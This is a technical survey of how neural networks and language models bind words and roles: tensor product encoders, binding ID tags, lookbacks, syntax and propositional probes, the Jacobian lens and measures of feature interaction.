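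A tensor product takes up a lot of room. Binding two vectors with 1,000 entries each produces a matrix with a million, and a residual stream has only a few thousand. The usual solution is to write the entries of $T$ in one long column, vec($T$), and apply a fixed matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$:

$$h = W\,\text{vec}(T) + b$$

For any one role, the formula multiplies the filler by a matrix. If the roles are a fixed set of positions, it therefore reduces to additive matrix binding plus a constant. The two methods differ when the role is itself a vector with many features. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that all the major schemes in the literature for binding symbols in vectors are special cases of this formula. A network that fits the formula therefore has the general form of such a code, but the fit doesn't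 identify which scheme the network uses.

The tensor product only partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. It lets a network store "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" with the same parts. But their second premise calls for an explanation of why a mind must be able to represent both, and nothing forces a network to use the tensor product. In 1990, Smolensky thought learning methods were still too weak to find out what networks would do by themselves.

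### What a sparse autoencoder would find

Suppose a network stores pairs as $z = x + Ay$, and $x$ and $y$ are both sparse sums of the same $m$ features. Then $z$ is a sparse sum of $2m$ vectors:

$$v_1, \ldots, v_m, Av_1, \ldots, Av_m$$

If $A$ is a random rotation, these $2m$ vectors are nearly perpendicular, which is when SAEs work best. Wattenberg and Viégas conclude that an SAE would probably recover all of them. The dictionary would then contain *chef* twice, once for each position, with no sign that the two entries stand for the same concept. They call such duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each feature, and a tree could produce one copy for every path.

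The SAE's features in this example are correct, since the network uses all $2m$ directions. But the dictionary doesn't include the matrix $A$, which maps every entry in the first half to its partner in the second. If researchers found $A$, they would have half as many concepts to label and one rule that covers all of them. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for it directly, since a single linear transformation that paired up many seemingly redundant features would be strong evidence that the network binds them this way.

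Echo features could also explain why the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes not the best one for controlling it. Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t'_i = t_i + At_{i-1}$$

If $v$ is the feature for toxic content, then after this layer $v$ indicates that the current token is toxic, and $Av$ indicates that the previous token was. A researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word like "the". Since $v$ is absent there, the probe learns $Av$ and predicts well. The researcher then tries to make the model less toxic by subtracting $Av$ everywhere.

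Suppose the toxicity of the next word equals 0.8 times the strength of $v$ plus 0.2 times the strength of $Av$. At a toxic token that follows another toxic token, subtracting $Av$ lowers the total only from 1 to 0.8, while subtracting $v$ lowers it to 0.2. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vector for prediction differed from the best vector for control. These results are weak evidence for echo features, because a probe can pick up many correlations unrelated to binding. Wattenberg and Viégas also describe their own arguments as conjectural.

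Tensor products between two rich vectors would be harder on an SAE. If $x$ has features with strengths $a_i$, $y$ has features with strengths $b_j$, and a linear map $\pi$ squeezes the matrix $xy^\top$ into the available space, then

$$\pi(xy^\top) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

The sum now runs over pairs of features, so a network with 1,000 features could have a million directions for an SAE to find, though many would be too rare for it to learn. *Inspiring* and *architecture* might each be common enough to enter the dictionary while their combination is not, and the missing directions would be what Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter. Binding by reference, in which matching tags link two tokens, could also go unnoticed, because the tags need not mean anything.

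The small model that Bricken and colleagues studied has one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but they found none for English prepositions in general. One would expect roughly this pattern if the model multiplied *preposition* by *topic*, but also if the SAE merged features to reduce its sparsity penalty, as in the example of the blue square. The dictionary alone cannot show which explanation is right. If the model does multiply the features, a method for factoring these entries could recover the simpler features and the way the model combines them.

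### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from the formula instead of the dictionary. They decide by hand which fillers and roles each input contains, run a trained network on the inputs and record its activations. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until $W\,\text{vec}(T) + b$ is as close as possible to those activations. The fitted formula, which they call a tensor product encoder, receives only a list of fillers and roles, not the activation it has to match.

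Zhang and McCoy began with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector from which a decoder produces the output. Three types of network learned to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 20, without error. Each task had 50,000 sequences. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the network's vector with the one from the formula, the decoder still produced the whole sequence correctly 99.97% of the time on average.

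The average R² (the share of the variance in the activations that the formula accounts for) was lower, at 0.94. One of the networks that reversed sequences had an R² of only 0.83, yet the decoder made no mistakes with the substituted vectors. Evidently, a sizeable part of an activation can be irrelevant to the task.

For natural language, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". With 77 occupations as subject or object and five verbs, this gives 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences, each with three filler-role pairs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which are trained to turn a sentence into one vector. For three language models, they used the final-layer vector at the full stop, because earlier work had found that it carries information about the preceding sentence. R² was 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. They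 suggest that the fit is worse because these vectors were not trained to summarise sentences.

The more ambitious part of the study uses each fitted formula to reconstruct four standard interpretability methods.

The first is the additive analogy, in which, for instance, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In the formula, changing the second item of a sequence from 1 to 5 always changes the activation by the same amount, since everything else cancels:

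$$h_{2,5,7} - h_{2,1,7} = W\,\text{vec}\big((f_5 - f_1)\,r_2^\top\big)$$

Zhang and McCoy computed this offset from the formula and applied it to one real activation. They then checked whether the result was closest to the right sequence or sentence. Their method worked at least as well as the usual version, which needs three real activations.

A linear probe for the subject of a sentence becomes an unbinding operation that approximately undoes $W$, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with each filler vector. On Qwen3-8B, probes constructed this way identified the subject 99.7% of the time and the object 98.3%, nearly as often as trained probes. On ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the constructed probe identified the subject 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the trained probe. The two kinds of probe also tend to fail together. In one network that reverses sequences,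 the trained probe identified the first token 58.7% of the time and the constructed probe 57.3%, while both identified the last token every time.

The constructed probes depend on one setting that Zhang and McCoy tune on a batch of 128 labelled activations. In the small networks, $T$ has 4,096 entries and the activation usually has 256, so no exact inverse exists. Zhang and McCoy offer no principled explanation for why an approximate inverse works.

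The constructed SAE had one latent for each filler-role pair, 159 in all, with encoder vectors from the formula. Its average R² was 0.96, slightly below that of trained SAEs. For the language models its R² was at least 0.98, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for the formula itself. This is probably because the SAE receives the real activation and its latents can take any strength, so it can pass on variation that the three words do not predict. Its R² is therefore a poor measure of how much of the activation the bindings explain.

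They also scored each latent by how often it was more active on a sentence containing its pair, such as *chef* as subject, than on one without it. The constructed SAEs averaged between 94.9% and nearly 100%. But this score hardly tests binding, because a latent that responded equally to *chef* in either position would score about 99.4%. It would tie on sentences with *chef* only as the object, and those are one in 77 of the negative examples.

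The last method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. A typical prompt is "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". If a researcher patches in the right activation from a prompt about a linguist, the answer changes to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead patched in the activation that the formula predicted, which they computed by adding the difference between the two subjects to the real activation. Across all layers and token positions, the effects of the two kinds of patch correlated at 0.9998 or higher in each of the three language models.

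This is direct evidence that the fitted vectors affect the model's behaviour, though not all of it concerns binding. In the early layers, patching works at the subject token. A language model processes text from left to right, so at that token it has processed only "the actor", and the formula needs little more than a vector for each occupation to succeed. The later layers are a better test of binding because patching works there at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole sentence.

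### A rule or a longer list

All four reconstructions could work even if the network had no rule for binding. Suppose a network stores *chef as subject* and *chef as object* as two unrelated vectors, does the same for every other word, and represents a sentence as the sum of three such vectors. Its analogies would hold because the unchanged vectors would still cancel. The formula would fit too, because Zhang and McCoy gave the filler vectors at least 128 dimensions and there are only 82 different words, so $W$ can map each filler-role pair to any vector. A good fit therefore shows that the contributions of subject, verb and object add up, but not that the vector for *chef* as object is related to the vector for *chef* as subject.

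We can test whether a network encodes words and positions systematically by leaving some word-position pairs out of the fit. If *linguist* appears only as a subject in the fitted examples, the formula can predict it as an object only if the network treats the two positions systematically. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with artificial networks whose codes they knew. The fitted formula extended to new pairs only when the code was systematic.

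In the sequence tasks, Zhang and McCoy withheld one digit at each position. On sequences containing at least one withheld digit-position pair, the decoder's accuracy averaged 94% and ranged from 82% to 100%. In the sentence data, they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. Average R² for the embedding models fell only from 0.97 on ordinary sentences to 0.95 on those with a withheld noun-role pair. They did not report this test for the language models.

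McCoy and colleagues did this with the same formula and a larger set of networks. R. Thomas McCoy worked on both studies and Smolensky on this one, so neither is an independent test of the idea. The baseline is strict. If three letters in a list are in positions where they never appeared in the data used for the fit, one might still identify the three letters and the three empty positions by elimination, even without systematic binding. There are 3! = 6 ways to match them, so the baseline is one in six, or 1 in $n!$ for $n$ withheld pairs. The formula beat this baseline for vectors at full stops in seven language models, and for GPT-OSS-20B in five of six tasks involving logic, code, arithmetic and grammar, with arithmetic the exception.

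These are the best results so far for the view that networks bind by rule, and they bear directly on the choice between 100 million entries and 1,100. They fall short of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the fit, and the network had seen them during training. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for combinations it has encountered. If so, a network could encode "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" by exactly the same rule without any guarantee that learning one would have led it to learn the other.

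### Templates, hand-picked roles and leftover variance

In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so a network that stored only word order would look exactly like one that stored grammatical relations. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with more varied sentences, including passives and subordinate clauses. Roles based on a word's distance from the start and end of the sentence fitted the vector at the full stop much better than roles based on the word's place in the grammar, which suggests that the vector mainly records word order.

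The result was different when GPT-OSS-20B was performing a task on the sentence, such as turning it into the passive. They fitted the vectors of all the tokens that varied between inputs, at every layer, and roles specific to the task worked best. When they replaced all these vectors with the formula's predictions, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. They could also edit the structure. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for *polite* in the object role and added the vector for *polite* in the subject role. The model then usually answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Over 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

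In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the roles. A supplied scheme can still fail. In McCoy and colleagues' tests on lists of letters, a scheme that defines each letter's role by its neighbours did worse than one based on positions, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. But researchers can only test the schemes they think of, and a scheme that fits may make distinctions the network doesn't. If a network counts positions only from the left, a formula with roles that count from both ends will fit it perfectly. Earlier work had some success in learning the roles automatically for small recurrent networks, but there is no comparable result for ordinary text, where nobody can list the fillers and roles in advance.

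The formula leaves between 26% and 36% of the variance unexplained in Zhang and McCoy's three language models. Their data contain nearly every combination of subject, verb and object, and each sentence produces one activation, so whatever the best possible sum of separate contributions misses must depend on particular combinations of words, as the pancake example suggests. But they may not have found the best sum. In the experiment with withheld nouns, the same method with the same settings fitted the embedding models better, with an average R² of 0.97 on ordinary sentences instead of 0.92. Some of the original unexplained variance may therefore come from the fitting.

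McCoy and colleagues found a hint that part of the remainder is noise. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from real vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, and 96% from the formula's approximations, even though it had never seen those in training. They think the language model follows the tensor product code imperfectly and the formula removes the deviations. They take this to support Smolensky's 1988 proposal that neural networks approach symbol systems without ever quite being them. They also allow that the deviations may be useful, for instance by letting a model combine strict structure with looser statistical patterns. The reconstruction test would not reveal any such use, because it only measures whether the words of a sentence can be recovered.

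## What relations have been found inside language models

A tensor product packs a whole structure into one vector. Transformers need this less because they keep a vector for every token, and their attention modules can fetch information from any earlier token. A transformer could leave "Bob" and "Thailand" at their own positions and mark them as belonging together. Wattenberg and Viégas list matching tags as one way a network might bind, and trained language models use something very similar.

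### Tags for who goes with what

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts and asked questions about them. In one example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to answer which city Bob lives in. A model can store in its weights that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but where Bob lives is given only in the prompt, so the model's activations must carry that information.

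Their hypothesis is that the model adds a tag, called a binding ID vector, to both members of a pair. The activation for a country $a$ in pair $k$ is then

$$z = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ depends only on the word and $b(k)$ only on the pair. Names follow the same formula with vectors of their own. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Suppose an activation has three entries, one for *France*, one for *Thailand* and one for the tag, which is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. The activation for France is (1, 0, 1), the activation for Thailand is (0, 1, −1), and Alice has the tag 1. Adding (0, 0, −2) to France's activation and subtracting it from Thailand's gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1). The country entries are unchanged, but Thailand now has Alice's tag, so the model should place her in Bangkok.

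Feng and Steinhardt did this with LLaMA 30B, an early language model from Meta, using 500 samples to estimate the difference between the two tags. Without intervention, the model answered correctly at least 99% of the time. When they exchanged the countries' tags, accuracy fell to 3% or less, and exchanging the names' tags had the same effect. Exchanging both restored it to at least 97%, since each name again matched its own country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The near-zero accuracy after a single exchange shows that the model consistently gave the other person's city, since a confused model would have been right about half the time.

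The tags look like part of a rule, because one fixed vector swaps the answers whatever names and countries the text contains. It would not do so if the model answered such questions with a separate vector for every pairing of a name and a country.

The tags that mark which items belong together also transfer between tasks. In texts with three people, where guessing gives 33%, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags and inserted others from a different task. Tags from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. Tags from a task with biographies reached only 47%. If much the same tag can link a person to a country and a shape to a colour, it probably doesn't specify the relation. The tag would mark Bob and Thailand as a pair, and the model would have to record elsewhere whether Bob lives there or was born there.

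Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound items by a different mechanism. They also found that vectors between two valid tags often work as tags, but that the model confuses two pairs whose tags are too close together. Longer lists might therefore cause more errors.

### Longer lists

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups. For example, a model might read that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then be asked what Tim loves. It could retrieve the answer using the position of Tim's pair, which is fourth (the positional mechanism). It could look for the pair that contains *Tim* (the lexical mechanism). Or it could already have a pointer to *tea* itself (what they call the reflexive mechanism).

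All three give the same answer here, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second text to tell them apart. In it, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's activation from the run on this text, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the run on the original text. If that activation contains "second pair", the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original. If it contains *Ann*, the answer should be "ale", and if it contains a pointer to *pie*, the answer should be "pie".

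They ran such tests on nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right one, so the model still represented the position, but imprecisely.

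The other two mechanisms make up for this, and word order determines which contributes more. The model can't attend to later tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" it can attach *Tim* to the token "tea" but can't attach *tea* to the token "Tim". It therefore can't use the lexical mechanism to answer who loves tea, and relies mainly on the reflexive one. When the answer comes last in its group, the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism.

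The evidence for a reflexive pointer needs a further check, because copying the word *pie* would have the same effect as copying a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. Copying the activation no longer made the model give the second text's answer, as one would expect if the activation held a pointer, since the original has no "cod" to point to. Copying the activation one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, did make it answer "cod".

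They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve centred on the group $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is larger in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one group, $i_L$ or $i_R$. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 scored by assigning every group the same probability. The comparison uses averages over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so the 0.95 means that the formula closely matches the model's typical behaviour, not that it predicts 95% of individual answers.

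The mix of mechanisms also changes with the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put irrelevant sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied more on position. But with 10,000 tokens of padding, the positional information had almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first. They suggest this may be why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

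This is a rule of a kind, and it covers names and foods the formula was not written for. But the strength of a binding in the model depends on the length of the list and the amount of padding, whereas the subject of an English sentence remains its subject however many words separate it from the verb. An accurate grammar of the model's relations would therefore need numerical weights.

### Pointers to a character's beliefs

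*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

Researchers found a recurring operation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as a marker for "first character". One copy, the address, is stored beside other information that the model may need later. The second copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that other information. Attention matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the information stored beside it.

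The model answers a question with two lookbacks. It uses the character and the container to determine whether the relevant drink was mentioned first or second, then uses that order to retrieve the drink.

An experiment by Prakash and colleagues supports the intermediate step. In the original story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is the first drink, "tea". The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second story into the model's run on the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That is wrong for both stories, but it is the answer one would expect if the activation contained "first drink" and the model then looked up the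 first drink in the original story.

If the text adds that one character can watch the other, the model appears to use another lookback to bring in what the observed character knows. Changing the sentence about visibility affects the answer only up to layer 23, and changing the later tokens affects it only after layer 31. Between those layers, Prakash and colleagues had to change both to affect the answer, presumably because a pointer works only with a matching address. Because the stories had only two characters, they couldn't determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves. They also used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the experiments explain its successes better than its mistakes.

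A model that works this way need not assemble the whole scene in any one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. Llama-3.1-70B was given texts describing seven boxes whose contents change, and probes on the final token's vector found no consistent record of what all the boxes contained. The probes could have missed a record in an unfamiliar form. But the model's equivalent of a complete sentence may not be in a single vector. Much of it may consist of addresses at different tokens, which the model connects only when a question requires it.

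In the experiments on tags and lookbacks, researchers changed the activations and observed the model's own answers. They did not use a decoder to translate activations into sentences, so the pairings and pointers are unlikely to be artefacts of one. But they chose the templates, which contain little beyond pairs and triples.

### Syntax

Syntax connects words in longer chains. In "the chef near the dogs sings", the verb comes right after "dogs", but its subject is "chef". Linguists draw such relations as a tree of links between words. In a common version, "sings" is one link from "chef" and two from "dogs".

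Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether activations contain these distances. They looked for one matrix $B$, the same for every sentence, such that

$$d(i,j) = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

approximates the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the words' activations. In the example, the distance should be about 1 for "sings" and "chef" and about 2 for "sings" and "dogs". To recover a tree, they connected all the words while keeping the total distance as small as possible.

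A procedure that builds trees from the distances between word activations in BERT, a language model from 2018, recovered roughly four out of five links in trees that linguists had annotated. The procedure produces a tree from any set of distances, even random ones, so getting a tree is not evidence that BERT represents one. The relevant test is how well the links match the annotations for new sentences, and a control network that combined words with random weights got about 60% of the links right. BERT's higher score is good evidence that its activations contain syntactic information, but BERT might not use it.

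Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether models use the syntax trees that probes recover from their activations. They took ambiguous sentences and altered the activations until a probe returned a different tree. Some models based on BERT then changed their predictions to match the new tree, but others did not.

McCoy and colleagues' edits, which moved "polite" from the object to the subject, also suggest that models use grammatical relations when a task depends on them. None of these results shows that a model builds a complete syntax tree for every sentence, and a model could do a great deal with a few relations computed as needed.

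### Statements assembled from words

Propositional probes try to translate a model's activations into statements such as *LivesIn(Greg, Peru)*. An earlier method, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), chose from a set of complete statements, so its output was always well formed. For texts about beakers of coloured liquid, it described every possible state of a beaker in a sentence, encoded the sentences with a language model and selected the one that best fitted the activations.

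In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) build statements out of words using Tulu-2-13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that follows instructions. Simple classifiers check each token for a name, country, food or occupation. The method then matches each country, food and occupation to the name with the most similar tag. The category determines the relation, so a country always yields *LivesIn*.

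To compare tags, Feng and colleagues had to find the part of the activations that contains them. In texts about two people and two countries, they first removed the difference between the tags, so that the model could no longer match people to countries. They then calculated how much small changes to a name's and a country's activations would together raise the probability of the right answer. The directions with the largest joint effects form what they call the binding subspace. When they swapped only this part of two names' activations, 50 dimensions out of 5,120, the model swapped the people's countries. This also worked in texts with three people, although they had found the subspace using texts with only two.

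They tested the probes on texts that imply six statements about two people. Some texts followed a fixed template. GPT-3.5 had rewritten others as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. In another test, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. For comparison, they also asked the model questions about each text.

| Text | All six right, model's answers | All six right, probes | Overlap, model's answers | Overlap, probes |
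|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short story | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translation | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template with misleading instruction | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Overlap is the number of statements in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number in either. One wrong link out of six gives 5/7, or about 0.71. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap on the template texts fell to 0.33. Finding all the words but getting only three of six links right gives the same score, since three correct and three incorrect statements give 3/9. The classifiers thus identify the words, while the information about who goes with what comes from the binding subspace.

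The misleading instruction had almost no effect on the probes, even though it made the model's answers much worse. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, after which the probes had an overlap of 0.68 and the answers 0.00. The model apparently continued to represent the pairs correctly while answering incorrectly. In texts about men and women in stereotypical occupations, however, gender bias affected the bindings too, though less than it affected the answers.

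So only the pairing in *LivesIn(Greg, Peru)* comes from the model, and the researchers supplied the rest of the statement's form. The method never checks the relation, so it would presumably return the same statement for a text in which Greg has just left Peru for good. It also depends on lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. With three people, the similarities didn't clearly separate the second from the third. However, the pairings were right for a sentence in which Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy "respectively", so the probes don't just match nearby words.

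### Words the model is ready to say

A decoder with a larger vocabulary avoids the need for such lists. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction in the activations to every token that a model can produce. The direction for "lemon" is the one that, on average, does most to make the model say "lemon", either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ would affect the final layer at that position and later ones, and average over 1,000 prompts:

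$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores gives a ranked list of words.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the copied sentence, the list included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" in layers after that. Neither number was in the prompt or the copied text. Read in layer order, the lists showed part of the calculation, but they didn't include the subtraction that leads from nine to seven.

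These representations also influence the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for another item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split a more general vector for each concept into a part made up of Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part succeeded in 59% of trials, though it accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, while swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%.

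When the researchers suppressed the lens directions as a whole, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. They compare this small set of representations to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a few pieces of information at a time available to many separate processes. They intervened on Anthropic's own models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

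The result is a smaller advance on composition than the word "workspace" might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues define the contents of the workspace at a given token and layer as a weighted sum of a few directions, usually no more than 25. A plain sum can't record whether the duck or the capybara is on top. The model could distinguish the two scenes by putting the words at different tokens or by using tags outside the workspace, but the lens's list for a single token would not show this. The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

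Another experiment suggests that this method may miss grammar in particular. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they prompted it only to predict the next word, it predicted an adjective, but "adjective" was never among the lens's leading words in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared among the leading words at three tokens. The model was sensitive to the grammatical category in both cases, but the lens showed the category's name only when the model had to report it. The lens lists words the model is ready to output, so it may omit the rules the model uses to form sentences.

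### Decoders that write sentences

Some decoders return full sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. They report that such decoders can recover information a model acquired through additional training, even when that information doesn't appear in the text the model is processing. The decoders are convenient for auditing because a researcher can ask about anything without deciding in advance which words to look for.

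The output of a decoder that is itself a language model is poor evidence of sentence-like structure in an activation, because the decoder will write grammatical English whatever it receives. Suppose an activation contained only *dog*, *man* and *bite*, with no information about who bit whom. The decoder would probably write that the dog bit the man, because dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs, and it would usually be right. A high score on ordinary texts therefore can't show whether the decoder read the relation from the activation or guessed it from the words.

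Texts in which the man bites the dog would make guessing harder. A stricter test, suggested by the binding experiments, would keep the words the same and exchange only the tags. If a decoder reports that Alice lives in France before the exchange and in Thailand after it, it must have obtained the pairing from the activations. If its report stays the same although the model's own answer has changed, the decoder has either supplied the pairing itself or relied on information that the model doesn't use to answer.

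## When features together do more than the sum of their effects

When a model represents the fact that Bob lives in Thailand, the effect of that fact on the model's output may depend on which other features are active. If every feature always had the same effect on the output, researchers could predict the effect of any combination by measuring each feature separately and adding the results. Features interact when this prediction fails.

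### Defining an interaction

Suppose a model gives an answer a score of 0 when neither of two features is active, 1 when either is active alone and 5 when both are. Adding the separate effects predicts 2 for the pair, so the interaction is 3. For features A and B and an output score $g$, the general formula is

$$I_{AB} = g(A, B) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\varnothing)$$

where $g(\varnothing)$ is the score without either feature. It distinguishes the two networks from the beginning of the report whose lists of active features were identical. The interaction between A and B is 1 in the network where C equals ReLU(A + B − 1), and 0 in the one where C equals (A + B)/2.

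How often two features are active together in a set of texts doesn't show whether they interact in the model. Features for *salt* and *pepper* might both be active in thousands of recipes, but if each raises the score of "kitchen" by the same amount whether or not the other is active, they don't interact. Other features might interact strongly even though they are rarely active together.

Binding, which records the role each item plays, is separate from interaction. Additive matrix binding, $Ax + By$, records which item came first by applying a different matrix to each item, although the items do not interact. ReLU(A + B − 1) makes features A and B interact strongly but treats them alike, so it does not record which is the subject and which is the object.

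The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the score. Suppose one feature doubles the odds of an answer and another triples them. Odds that start at 1 rise to 2 with the first feature, 3 with the second and 6 with both. Adding the two separate increases would give only 4, so the interaction is 2. On a logarithmic scale, the effects add and the interaction is 0. Researchers often use logits, the scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds of one against the other.

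Removing features instead of adding them reverses the sign of the interaction. In the first example, removing either feature lowers the score by 4, while removing both lowers it by 5, which is less than 4 + 4. If either feature were enough by itself, the scores would be 0 with neither feature and 1 with one or both, so removing one would change nothing and removing both would lower the score by 1. When removing both features lowers the score by more than the sum of the separate removals, this suggests that the features can substitute for each other.

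*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in some layers, removing two French features together harmed a model's predictions on French text by more than the sum of the separate effects, while the effects on Spanish and Japanese text roughly added up. The paper calls this synergy, but one would expect the same pattern from features that back each other up. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that in a model of single-cell biology, removing two features together had less effect than the sum of the separate effects for all 20 pairs tested. The paper calls this redundancy, but two features that need each other would also produce this pattern.

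### Measuring how much interactions matter

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how much of a model's behaviour interactions account for. They pick one layer and one token of a prompt, take the 16 SAE features most active there and remove random subsets of them:

$$\tilde{h}(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of features they keep, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, then run the rest of the model and record a score $g(S)$, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

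Sixteen features have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets. For each prompt they sample 384, use 256 to fit a simple formula for $g$ and test it on the other 128. A first-order formula has a constant and one number per feature. A pairwise formula adds a number for each of the 120 pairs. The SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR, of order $r$ is the share of the variance in the score that remains unexplained by the best formula with terms for at most $r$ features:

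$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_r} \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}[g(S)]}$$

where $\mathcal{A}_r$ is the set of such formulas. In the example with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 5, suppose each feature has a one-half chance of staying. The mean is 1.75 and the variance is 3.6875. The best first-order formula predicts −0.75, 1.75, 1.75 and 4.25, so it is off by 0.75 every time, and its squared error is 0.5625. SAR₁ is therefore 0.5625/3.6875, or about 15%. Ma and colleagues prove that with these chances each pair contributes the square of its average interaction divided by 16. Here that is 9/16, which is again 0.5625.

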